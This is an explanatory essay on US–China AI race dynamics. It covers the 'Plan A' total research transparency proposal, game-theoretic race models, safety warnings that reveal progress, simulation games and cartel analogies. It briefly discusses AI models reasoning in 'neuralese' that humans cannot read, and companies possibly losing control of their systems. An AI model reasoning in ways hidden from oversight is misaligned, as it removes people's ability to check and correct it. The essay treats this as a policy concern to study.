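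A rough calculation shows where such a figure could come from. In the authors' example, a secret project has the equivalent of 500,000 H100s when the world has 200 million, about half of them used for research. The secret project therefore has about one two-hundredth of the open projects' research compute. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that, at a guess, a tenth of the compute makes research about three times slower. By that guess, the secret project would need about twelve years to do what the open projects could do in one, or less if it could borrow ideas from everyone else.

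The deal's collapse could be more dangerous than a hidden project. By then both countries would have built many more chips, so a new race would be faster than the one they had stopped. Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each government would hold switches that could destroy the other's new data centres. If officials didn't trust the switches, the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. Kokotajlo considers this a fail-safe, not an essential part of the plan.

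### Total research transparency

Plan A proposes "total research transparency". Outsiders could see nearly everything that frontier AI researchers see, including their code, their experiments and the written reasoning of their models. Anyone could also buy computing time in the research data centres and run experiments on unfinished models. This is much more openness than verifying the deal requires, since auditors from the two governments would be enough for that.

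Some things would stay secret, most importantly the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), because anyone who copies them has the model. No human, inside or outside the company, could look at the weights directly. Much of the training data would also stay hidden. Separate data centres would serve customers, whose conversations would be private, at least in principle.

To make theft harder, the research data centres would send out only about one megabyte per second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything sent. Alexander writes that smuggling out a model's weights at that speed would take decades, which seems too optimistic. A one-terabyte file, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each, would take twelve days, and only a file of several hundred terabytes would take decades. For smaller models, the protection would have to come mainly from people noticing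 something odd in the public copy.

Total research transparency is supposed to slow the race in two ways. It would make cheating harder, because a company would have to fool every interested expert instead of a few busy auditors. It would also make some kinds of racing pointless, because a company would gain little by going first if every competitor could immediately see and copy what it found. One example is the race to adopt "neuralese", a way for AI models to reason in strings of numbers that people can't read. Many researchers would rather keep models reasoning in ordinary language so that people can check it, but each company is tempted to try neuralese in case a competitor does.

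This second effect is unusual because it changes the payoffs, not just what a state believes about its rival. If the rival immediately shared in whatever a racing state discovered, racing alone might be worth less than slowing down together, which would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But this works only for ideas, so a state could still get ahead by amassing chips or by building on everyone else's ideas in a hidden laboratory.

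The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) quotes at length a prediction of how governments would handle a visible AI breakthrough in 2031. In this scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI system pick up new skills on the job. Companies and nonprofits all over the world notice at once. The discovery could be worth a great deal of money, but it would undermine safety testing, because developers test a model before release and this one would keep changing afterwards. Chinese regulators think it is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban, provided that the United States adopts one too.

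In this story, the American government learns of the work almost immediately, so it can object while the work is still at an early stage. But by the time the ban arrives, everybody has seen the idea. The paper itself says this would be "a huge gift" to any covert project.

### Four degrees of openness

The paper compares total research transparency with three alternatives. The last column of the table gives the paper's guess at how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders.

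| Option | What outsiders could see | What would stay inside | New frontier models? | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and experiments | Model weights and much of the training data | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports approved by both governments, with parts removed | Code and experiments, which auditors could inspect on site | Yes | 47% |
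| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing about the research | The research, the researchers and the auditors | Yes | 14% |
| Shutting research down | Chip declarations and the results of inspections | Existing algorithms | No | No new algorithms to leak |

Under filtered transparency, researchers could go home at night with what they remembered, so almost half of the progress would still leak, by the paper's estimate. Algorithmic security would prevent this by keeping researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their communications. Outsiders would then have to trust the auditors' judgment without being able to check it. The public could still use the finished products under all three options that permit new models. The fourth option resembles the MIRI treaty.

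The authors chose total transparency because they fear bad regulation more than covert projects. They argue that if only a few officials and company employees know the facts, nobody else can correct the mistakes of those few, and the employees have an interest in playing down the danger. They estimate that publishing everything would leak only 20 percentage points more than filtering, which supports their choice. But they describe these figures as very rough and say they aren't security experts. If filtering worked better than they think, their choice would be harder to defend.

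### Objections and replies

Some critics oppose publishing algorithms at all. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that someone may find a learning method so efficient that it makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. Publishing the method would make it available to everyone, and controls on large data centres would not help. He wanted governments to restrict AI research as they have restricted work on radar and nuclear weapons, and to let only researchers with security clearances see it. He also wanted China and the United States to keep officials and scientists in each other's laboratories at all times.

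One Plan A author replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to them if the political will appeared. Another participant pointed out that both governments would still learn of the dangerous method and either could use it in secret, so the two rivals would have as much reason as before to suspect each other. That is a good answer for the United States and China, but it doesn't remove the danger from everybody else. Plan A's own protection is to get most progress from adding compute and to discourage new algorithms, so there is less to leak.

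A more practical objection is that the plan would destroy some of the world's most valuable intellectual property and much of America's lead. Its proponents expect the leading companies and much of the US government to oppose it for this reason. Also, if the deal later collapsed, dozens of companies might be close to superintelligence instead of two or three. The proponents reply that letting one company or country control the most powerful AI would be worse, and that the kill switches would limit the damage.

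The loss of the American lead is also supposed to attract China. Alexander argues that China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that the Chinese government sees things this way. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and notes that China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and many other things. A confident rising power may not believe that it needs such an invasive agreement. Kokotajlo conceded that this would weaken the case for China to sign, but said that it would strengthen the case for the United States, because whoever is falling behind has more to gain from a deal. But both governments have to want the deal at the same time.

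The same critic's main complaint is that Plan A explains how the two countries would watch each other and how each could wreck the other's data centres, but not how they would settle a disagreement. In the 2031 episode they shout until one gives way, and the general rule is that a majority of countries decides, "weighted by bargaining clout". Trade agreements, by contrast, normally set out a procedure for disputes. He adds that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A government might also wreck the other's data centres over a dispute unrelated to AI.

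Kokotajlo replied that his team had deliberately left the procedure open and would welcome a better one. He thinks research transparency and the kill switches would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise a solution to each dispute. He may be right, but the critic also asked why a government would sign. Officials in Washington or Beijing would be giving the other country power over a growing part of their economy, and they would surely want to know beforehand what happens when the two sides disagree.

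The critic also fears what governments would do with so much access. According to his essay, the plan's guarantee that nobody will store users' conversations covers only 100,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, about a millionth of the 100 billion that would have no such protection. Kokotajlo answered that Plan A would still work with much more privacy, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives. But neither government would have much reason to protect its citizens' privacy from itself, and the other might not care. Citizens could also see very little of what either government does, even if the two governments watch each other closely.

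In the scenario, almost nothing important happens until the United States and China reach an agreement. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may now regret this, because China would be more likely to agree if the United States had already imposed good rules on its own companies. He also took seriously a criticism from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks that talk of a race with China helps keep the race going.

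### Cotra's case for standing access

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports total research transparency for a different reason. She had recently helped to assess the risk that AI companies might lose control of their systems. METR had to send the companies a list of questions that were each obviously connected to that risk. The companies' lawyers and press officers then reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had disclosed. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without seeing the plans, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

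Questions fixed in advance require the people asking them to know what they are looking for. Cotra's team could ask whether a company used neuralese, for example, but couldn't ask it to describe its training in detail and then look for anything unexpected. With standing access, outside scientists could follow up anything that looked strange and discuss it with whomever they liked. Standing access would also make rules easier to write. A regulator who can't see much has to define every forbidden practice precisely. If experts at rival companies could watch the work as it happened, they could point out breaches of a rule's spirit, so the rule wouldn't have to be written out in full.

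Even so, Cotra doesn't expect governments to adopt total research transparency. It would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to reveal their secrets and persuading the United States to give up much of its lead. She thinks a weaker system of outside audits is more likely, and METR is trying to develop one. She is especially hopeful about placing evaluators inside the companies, much as Amodei proposed in September. But she thinks any such system would give people less reason to trust the AI they depend on than total transparency would.

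## Does knowing a rival's progress make a race safer?

Most plans for opening up AI research assume some agreement about what each side may do. Without one, a government that learned how far its rival had got could relax if the rival was far behind, or skip safety tests if the rival was close. Researchers have built formal models to work out which reaction is more likely, and in several of them more information can make a race more dangerous.

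### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

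The winner's safety is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and also runs from 0 to 1. At zero enmity, the losing team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

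Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions: nobody knows any team's capability, including their own; each team knows only its own; or everyone knows everyone's. In 2013, they thought real teams came close to not knowing their own capability, because developers knew what money and talent they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

With two teams and full information, the result takes only a few steps to derive. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ (delta), and suppose that the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the trailing team has to make up the difference by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, and its payoff would be about *s* − Δ, since that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

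*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/*e* without tempting the other team to overtake. It has no reason to choose less, because less safety would raise the risk of disaster without improving its chance of winning. Safety can't exceed 1, so the leader's safety is Δ/*e* or 1, whichever is smaller.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The trailing team could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but that would be worth no more to it than the 0.3 (half of 0.6) it gets by letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader can be completely safe and still win. But if the two teams know they are level, the winner's safety is zero, even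 if enmity is slight.

Reducing enmity makes a race safer unless the leader is already far enough ahead to be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing this by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same formula to study a promise by AI companies to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If companies pledge half of the profits and value the donations as highly as their own earnings, effective enmity halves. With a lead of 0.3 and an initial enmity of 1, this would double the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6. Bova and colleagues also found that companies would often accept a wider range of such pledges once they knew one another's capabilities. Knowing rivals' capabilities, which makes a race more dangerous, might therefore also make it easier to agree to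 share the benefits of winning, although governments would have to share something other than profits.

### When more information raises the risk

A lead of 0.3 is only one possibility. To compare the three conditions fairly, one has to average the risk over all the capabilities that the teams might have. For two teams, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (µ) | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
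|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition, because a team that knows neither its own abilities nor its rival's has only an average chance that cutting corners will decide the race. But developers can't forget what they have learned about their own abilities, so in practice governments have to choose between secrecy, where each team knows only its own abilities, and disclosure, where each team knows both. According to the paper's abstract, information increases the danger, but in the first row of the table, disclosure is clearly safer than secrecy.

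The maximum, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Under secrecy, a team takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team usually wins only if its rival is weak too. Under disclosure, the winner takes large risks whenever the rival is close behind, however strong both are. Doubling µ roughly halves the chance that the two teams are very close, but it cuts the chance that both are very weak by three-quarters. Secrecy therefore becomes safer than disclosure once µ passes about 1.7 with an enmity of 0.5, or 1 with an enmity of 1.

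More competitors also make disclosure more dangerous, because the two best teams are then likely to be closer together. But under secrecy, extra teams can reduce the risk when µ is high, because the winner of a large field is rarely a weak team taking large risks to catch up.

These results assume that the teams race only once. Rivals who kept watching each other could reward restraint and punish cheating, which would give them other reasons to want information. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need. They did not consider a team that shows its rivals its safety tests but hides its capability, as many of the milder proposals for AI would have developers do.

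### Races in which luck matters

In Armstrong's model the team with the best score is certain to win, so even a tiny advantage is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, adapted the model to two states and allowed for luck. In their version, a state that is ahead is merely more likely to win, with a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)).

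Here the lead is the difference between the two states' scores after subtracting each state's safety, and *m* measures decisiveness, or how reliably a small lead results in victory. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 2, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20.

Disclosure then has two opposing effects. Rivals who find that they are far apart relax, since the weaker state has little hope of winning and the stronger one has little to fear. Rivals who find that they are close cut their safety sharply, since either could win. In the authors' simulations, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, disclosure is safer than secrecy when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous when it is higher. (The difference disappears again when *m* is enormous, because at these values Armstrong's formulas give a risk of about 49% either way.)

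Luck makes cutting corners less rewarding, particularly in a race that both states know to be close. If two states are level and one of them cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 88% when luck matters little (*m* = 20), but only to 55% when luck matters more (*m* = 2). Evenly matched states therefore become much more careful as luck becomes more important. A state that doesn't know whether its rival is close adjusts its safety more slowly, and under secrecy weak states keep taking risks with safety.

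Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 an atomic bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could be confident that extra effort would pay off. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans and British knew enough to forecast when they could have a bomb, and they sped up their work. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is best early in a technology's development, while secrecy is safer near the end.

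They offer other historical cases. Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, showed Americans that they were in a close race, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals. Albert Einstein's regret about the atomic bomb illustrates the opposite danger, that secrecy can hide a large gap. He later said that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail.

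These cases show that each reaction is possible, but they were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't show which reaction is more common. They also fit the model loosely, because it is about states neglecting safety, whereas Eisenhower's main response to Sputnik was to speed up a programme.

The paper's basic model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are also dangerous, the paper finds that both states become less careful, because each bears all the disadvantages of its own caution and gets only part of the benefit. This result is probably more important for AI than the previous one, since a trailing developer could lose control of a system just as a leading one could. The basic model may therefore be too optimistic.

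*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related study of states, complicates the idea that the closest races are the most dangerous. In the study, a very hostile state that is slightly behind will use a technology before it is safe to gamble for an advantage. If that state catches up, it no longer needs to gamble, so the shared risk falls. Seeing that a rival is close behind might therefore be worse than seeing that it has drawn level, at least between bitter enemies.

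It is hard to know how decisive the AI race is. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues cautioned against assuming that success was near, citing experts who thought transformative AI was still decades away. That warning is now badly outdated. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive when developers are improving an existing technology and can foresee what their efforts will achieve, which describes frontier AI much better now than it did in 2023.

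American and Chinese models also look fairly close. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi model, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) judged that China could close a gap quickly even if newer American systems pulled ahead again. Eight days earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted China would have a model comparable to Anthropic's Fable before the first quarter of 2027. If the two countries are close, more disclosure could confirm it and make both hurry. But such comparisons rest mainly on released models, and the unreleased ones may be further apart. A government can't know beforehand how the two countries would react to disclosure, because that depends on the facts disclosed.

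### When doubt replaces weapons

A weaker country may care less about winning a race than about not being attacked, and uncertainty about its weapons may be enough to protect it. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) analyses a big power, A, and a small power, B, which may or may not have weapons of mass destruction. A can find out only if B admits inspectors. Some leaders of A would never attack, some would always attack, and opportunists would attack only if they thought B was probably unarmed.

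Suppose, for illustration, that an opportunistic leader would gain 3 by attacking B if it were unarmed and lose 7 if it were armed. Attacking would then lose on average if the chance that B is armed exceeds 30%. B would need real weapons to deter this leader if inspectors always revealed the truth, but if nobody could check, a chance above 30% would be enough, and B might decide not to build any.

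In the model, full disclosure makes B certain to try to arm, while ambiguity can make B less likely to try, which may leave both countries better off. Ambiguity helps in this way only when weapons are neither too cheap nor too expensive. If they are cheap, B builds them even under ambiguity. If they are expensive enough, B wouldn't build them even with inspectors present, and A does best by insisting on inspections. Baliga and Sjöström also found that a demand for inspections can encourage B to arm, because B then expects its weakness to be exposed.

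Ambiguity also leads to damaging mistakes, since some opportunists will attack even though B is armed. It doesn't stop leaders who would attack in any case. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 anyway.

Talks can sometimes restrain states even when nobody reveals any weapons. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) considers two countries that probably both prefer mutual restraint, as in an assurance game. Fear can still make an arms race certain, because each country knows that the other might be a rare type that always wants more weapons. But if that type is rare enough, talks alone can reduce the chance of an arms race almost to zero.

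The case for ambiguity doesn't apply easily to the United States and China. Both already have advanced AI and nuclear weapons, so neither needs to bluff to prevent an invasion. The argument fits a smaller country better, or one that has fallen far behind and fears what the leader would do if it found out. Even then, the leader might believe the bluff and speed up its own work, as the United States did when it overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

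### Safety warnings that reveal progress

A developer can reveal its progress while trying to make everyone safer. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory, A, that has found proof of a dangerous ability in its AI, such as breaking into widely used software. If it publishes a warning, defenders can repair the software. But advanced projects are more likely to turn up such dangers, so a rival laboratory, B, may take the warning as a sign that A has moved ahead and speed up its own research. The outcome depends on these quantities:

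- *q* is the chance that A is advanced, given that it has found the danger.
- *u* is how likely B must think it is that A is advanced before speeding up is worthwhile, taking into account the danger that A has confirmed.
- *K_H* is what A loses if B speeds up and A is advanced. *K_L* is the smaller loss if A is not advanced and so has less of a lead to protect.
- *b* is A's reward for reporting, which includes the benefit to A of repairing the software as well as any payment or good publicity.

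Preparing a report also costs A something, and A stays silent when the cost is too high. If *q* is no greater than *u*, B never speeds up in response to a warning. If *q* is greater than *u*, B speeds up with probability *b*/*b*†, up to a maximum of 1, where the threshold *b*† is

*b*† = *K_H* + (1 − *q*) × *u* × (*K_H* − *K_L*) / (*q* − *u*).

With *q* = 0.6, *u* = 0.4, *K_H* = 2 and *K_L* = 1, the threshold is 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1)/0.2, or 2.8. A reporting reward of 1.4 is half the threshold, so a warning has a 50% chance of making B speed up.

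To see why B responds only half the time, suppose it ignored every warning. Advanced laboratories would then report as often as others, and 60% of warnings would come from them. Speeding up is worthwhile for B once that share reaches 40%, so B would start responding. If B instead sped up after every warning, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by reporting and gain at most 1.4, so it would keep quiet. Every warning would then come from a laboratory without much of a lead, and B would have no reason to respond. When B responds half the time, advanced laboratories withhold just enough of their findings that 40% of warnings come from them, and B does equally well whether it speeds up or not.

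Rewarding laboratories for warnings therefore makes B speed up more often, in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose the reward doubles from 0.7 to 1.4. Twice as many warnings appear, and each is twice as likely to make B speed up, so the number that do so quadruples. But the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories is still 40%, so someone who looked only at the published warnings would notice only that there were more of them.

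Warnings can still reduce the risk of an accident if repairs lower it by more than the rival's haste raises it. In Ding's numerical example, repairs lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a rival's acceleration raises it by 4. If B speeds up half the time, its acceleration adds an average of 2 points, so each warning lowers the risk by 1 point overall. Warnings become harmful if B speeds up more than three-quarters of the time, which in the example above would happen with a reward of more than 2.1.

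Ding also proves that warnings reduce the risk of an accident if a laboratory's only reason for reporting is to prevent one that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory pays for the report and suffers from its rival's response, so it won't publish unless the warning makes an accident less likely overall. Warnings may not reduce the risk if the laboratory also wants publicity, a subsidy or protection from lawsuits, or if they protect its own customers while the rival's haste endangers other people. A modest subsidy for reporting may still be useful, because laboratories that ignore the harm to others will report too little, but a large one can make accidents more likely.

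Adding a confidential way to warn defenders would help considerably. In Ding's example, the chance that a public warning provokes the rival falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk becomes more than six times as large. Advanced laboratories can use the confidential channel when they fear revealing their lead. Such a channel would be harder to arrange between states, because American and Chinese organizations use much of the same software. Including Chinese defenders might inform the Chinese government, but excluding them would leave their computers exposed.

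The model assumes that B could still catch up. Ding notes that if A's lead looked too large to close, news of it would discourage B. Similarly, rivals who are far apart in the race relax in Emery-Xu's model.

### The Mythos Preview disclosure

Ding's main real-world example is Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had developed this model but would not release it to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic brought together companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft to secure critical software (Anthropic, 2026).

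When Anthropic presented its unreleased model, Mythos, defenders learned that they had urgent repairs to make and competitors learned how good the model was. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". People in China also saw it as both a warning and a sign of progress. According to a commentary in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, Anthropic had to publicize the threat to make anyone defend against it. Founder Park, a Chinese publication for entrepreneurs, published a pessimistic view of the prospects for open laboratories with weaker models. In June, Li (2026), an official at a Chinese state-linked think tank, wrote that the AI breakthrough and the growing power of a few technology companies might intensify geopolitical competition. The Next Web later described anxiety in Beijing about Mythos in the weeks before Xi Jinping's planned September visit to the United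 States.

This evidence shows that competitors noticed, but not that any of them sped up. Ding concedes that public records can't show whether OpenAI changed its release schedule. OpenAI soon expanded its programme giving trusted security specialists access to its models, but it had started that programme in February, and wider access for defenders doesn't show that its research sped up. Moonshot's Kimi model came out about three months after the announcement, but the company could have planned it long before.

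The disclosure is also an imperfect test of Ding's model, in which B learns of the danger and has to guess at A's progress. Anthropic published summaries of its AI model's benchmark results along with the warning, so competitors could see much of its progress directly. If a competitor sped up, it would be hard to tell whether the warning or the benchmark results had prompted it.

Better evidence that AI companies respond to news of a competitor's progress comes from mathematics. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Since rumors were enough to prompt this effort, keeping quiet about progress may not prevent such responses for long.

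Revealing a powerful AI model can also persuade a government to restrain its own companies. President Trump at first left the industry alone to protect America's lead over China. By July, Axios reported, senior officials were debating rules for laboratories to follow before releasing their most powerful models, and the power of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had put pressure on him to regulate. Ding's model doesn't include a government that could react this way.

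### What players did in simulated races

In a role-playing game, people can respond to a rival's progress in ways that a simple model doesn't allow. In Intelligence Rising, teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies as AI advances. Each turn, they choose research projects and up to two policy actions, and they can keep either secret. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

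In games where all research was public, the companies almost always raced to advance their technology. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the final turn, sometimes after someone published a breakthrough they could all use. If any of these systems turned out to be unsafe, the game ended badly. But with secrecy, governments and companies hacked one another and stole research, and most players behaved worse in private than in public. In one example, the Microsoft player signed a treaty against advancing AI before the necessary safety research was complete, then secretly advanced it anyway.

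In quite a few games, the team in second place learned that it was behind, perhaps from published research or spying, and attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI. In Emery-Xu's model, learning the truth tends to calm a state that is far behind, because the state can choose only how careful to be. Players in the games could also use force, and some did when they thought that losing would threaten their country's survival. For this reason, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that an agreement protecting each state's independence was essential.

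Building up conventional military power seemed to cause less instability than building up the capacity for cyberattacks. The facilitators suggested that this might be because players could see the military build-up, which would favor openness. But they also thought that players regarded cyberattacks as a less serious breach of international norms, which could explain the difference just as well.

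Players talked a great deal about safety, especially when representing companies. But no team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

None of this is strong evidence of what real governments would do. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many moves and co-wrote the study. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, and it isn't clear how accurately they portrayed Chinese leaders. The designers also set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. Nobody ran matching sets of games with open and secret research, so it is impossible to tell how much of the racing was due to openness.

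In the few games where players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, at least one team with substantial research resources usually cheated. The facilitator made cheating harder the more effort players had put into verification, then secretly asked each team whether it would comply.

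## Can rivals who watch each other agree to slow down?

Rival states deal with each other for years, so each can decide whether to hold back next month based on what the other did this month. Game theorists call this a repeated game. Repetition can make slowing down worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as each side can see what the other has done.

Suppose that two states face the same prisoner's dilemma every month. Each gets 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 4. Both follow what game theorists call a grim trigger: they slow down until the other races, and then race forever. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to next month compared with this one. A state that keeps slowing gets 3 on average. A state that cheats gets 4 in the first month and 2 from then on, so its weighted average is

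4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, or 4 − 2*d*.

Slowing is at least as good as cheating if *d* is one half or more. *Cartel Stability under Quality Differentiation* (2018) applies the same test to firms that might leave a price-fixing cartel.

If the other state needs *k* months to notice, the cheating state collects 4 each month until then, and the condition becomes *d*ᵏ ≥ 1/2. Both states must therefore be more patient when detection is slower, with *d* at least 0.79 for a three-month lag and at least 0.89 for a six-month lag.

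The threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival who is racing. But it works only on a state that cares about the later months. A government that expects to gain a decisive advantage before its rival notices has little reason to fear punishment.

### Cartels that keep secrets from their members

A cartel is a fairly good analogy for an agreement to slow AI down. Its members promise to hold back, each would profit by breaking the promise, and no court will enforce it. Since a 1964 article by George Stigler, economists have generally thought that cartels last longer when their members can watch one another's prices and sales. Yet the European Commission has uncovered several cartels that deliberately prevented this. In a graphite cartel, the members passed round a calculator and each secretly entered its own sales, so they all learned the total but not one another's figures.

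Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) offer an explanation in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*. Information helps cartel members catch cheats and set the most profitable joint price, but it also helps a cheat choose when and how to cheat. Wolitzky told MIT News (*Study offers new view of how cartels work*) that a firm thinking of entering another's market "can do it better" if it has information about that market.

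Better information can make cheating on a cartel more profitable without making it easier to catch, as a small example shows. A cartel has given each firm its own home market, where demand is equally likely to be weak or strong. The home firm charges $4 and sells 4 units when demand is weak, and charges $6 and sells 6 when it is strong. Each dollar off the price would sell one more unit. An intruder has costs of $1 a unit. If it doesn't know the level of demand, it does best to charge just under $4, which wins all the sales in either case and earns it about $18 on average. If it does know, it can raise its price to just under $6 when demand is strong, and its average profit rises to about $21. The home firm notices the intrusion either way.

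Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in such markets, firms need more patience to keep their agreement when they know more about each other. The proof assumes that a firm always notices an intruder and doesn't need its competitors' data to set its own price. If intrusions are harder to notice, a moderate amount of information can be best. The older view still holds when all firms receive the same information and act only on that. More information then never makes cooperation harder, because firms can agree to ignore what they don't need. This reasoning fails for private information, because nobody can make a firm ignore what it has learned privately.

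Real cartels seem to have understood the danger. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) studies a ring of bidders that agreed in advance who would win each contract. When the ring worried about defection, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the members who were supposed to lose. A member who wanted to steal the contract then had to guess how low to bid, and might betray the others and still lose.

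An AI agreement could run into the same problem. A government that knew exactly how long its rival would need to restart its data centres, or which safety problems were holding it up, would know the best moment to cheat. This is an argument for having inspectors report only whether each side is complying. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (2026), Sugaya and Wolitzky similarly find that an intermediary can maximize a cartel's profits by disclosing only part of what it knows. But better monitoring is probably worth more to states than it was to the cartels, because a secret training run may be very hard to find, while a firm will almost certainly notice when somebody else supplies its customers.

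### Stopping for good

Unlike cheating in a cartel, which only costs the other members money, the race in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* endangers everyone. Two firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed. Each earns more as it advances and less as its rival advances. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may wipe out all future profits for both. Each firm decides only when to stop, and it can't start again. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

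Suppose that each firm immediately sees the other stop. The paper proves that neither will go beyond the level at which a firm would choose to stop if its rival had already stopped there:

1. At that level, a firm racing alone would rather stop, because more progress would add less to its profits than it took away in risk.
2. If one firm stops there, the other will therefore see this and stop too.
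3. Each firm knows that it can end the race in this way, and prefers that to racing on.

So perfect observation keeps the race from going on forever, but the firms may still go much too far. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profits at the rate *b* + *c*/2 by advancing. Here *b* is the growth both firms would enjoy if they advanced together, and *c* measures how much of the profit goes to whoever is ahead. The rate of disaster starts at *h* and grows exponentially at rate *k* as the technology advances. The firms will go no further than

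(1/*k*) × ln[(*b* + *c*/2)/*h*].

With *b* = 0.3, *h* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.4, this limit is 1.0 if being ahead doesn't matter (*c* = 0) and 3.5 if *c* is 1. Two firms that could bind themselves to stop together would choose 1.0 in both cases, since neither gains an edge when they advance together. But they can't bind themselves, and when *c* is 1, each would do better by going a little further alone if both were about to stop at 1.0. The paper's lower limit, the level a firm would reach even if its rival never advanced, is then about 1.9. Even with perfect transparency, both firms therefore end up between 1.9 and 3.5, well above the 1.0 they would have chosen together.

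Now suppose that firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, rather than that it has cheated. A firm that stops first loses ground until its rival finds out, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the average lag is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although the firms might still manage to stop. In the paper's numerical example, the cutoff is a lag of 15 units of time, or 15 years if a unit is a year. If detection is fast enough, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, so they overshoot. The paper's upper limit on the average overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

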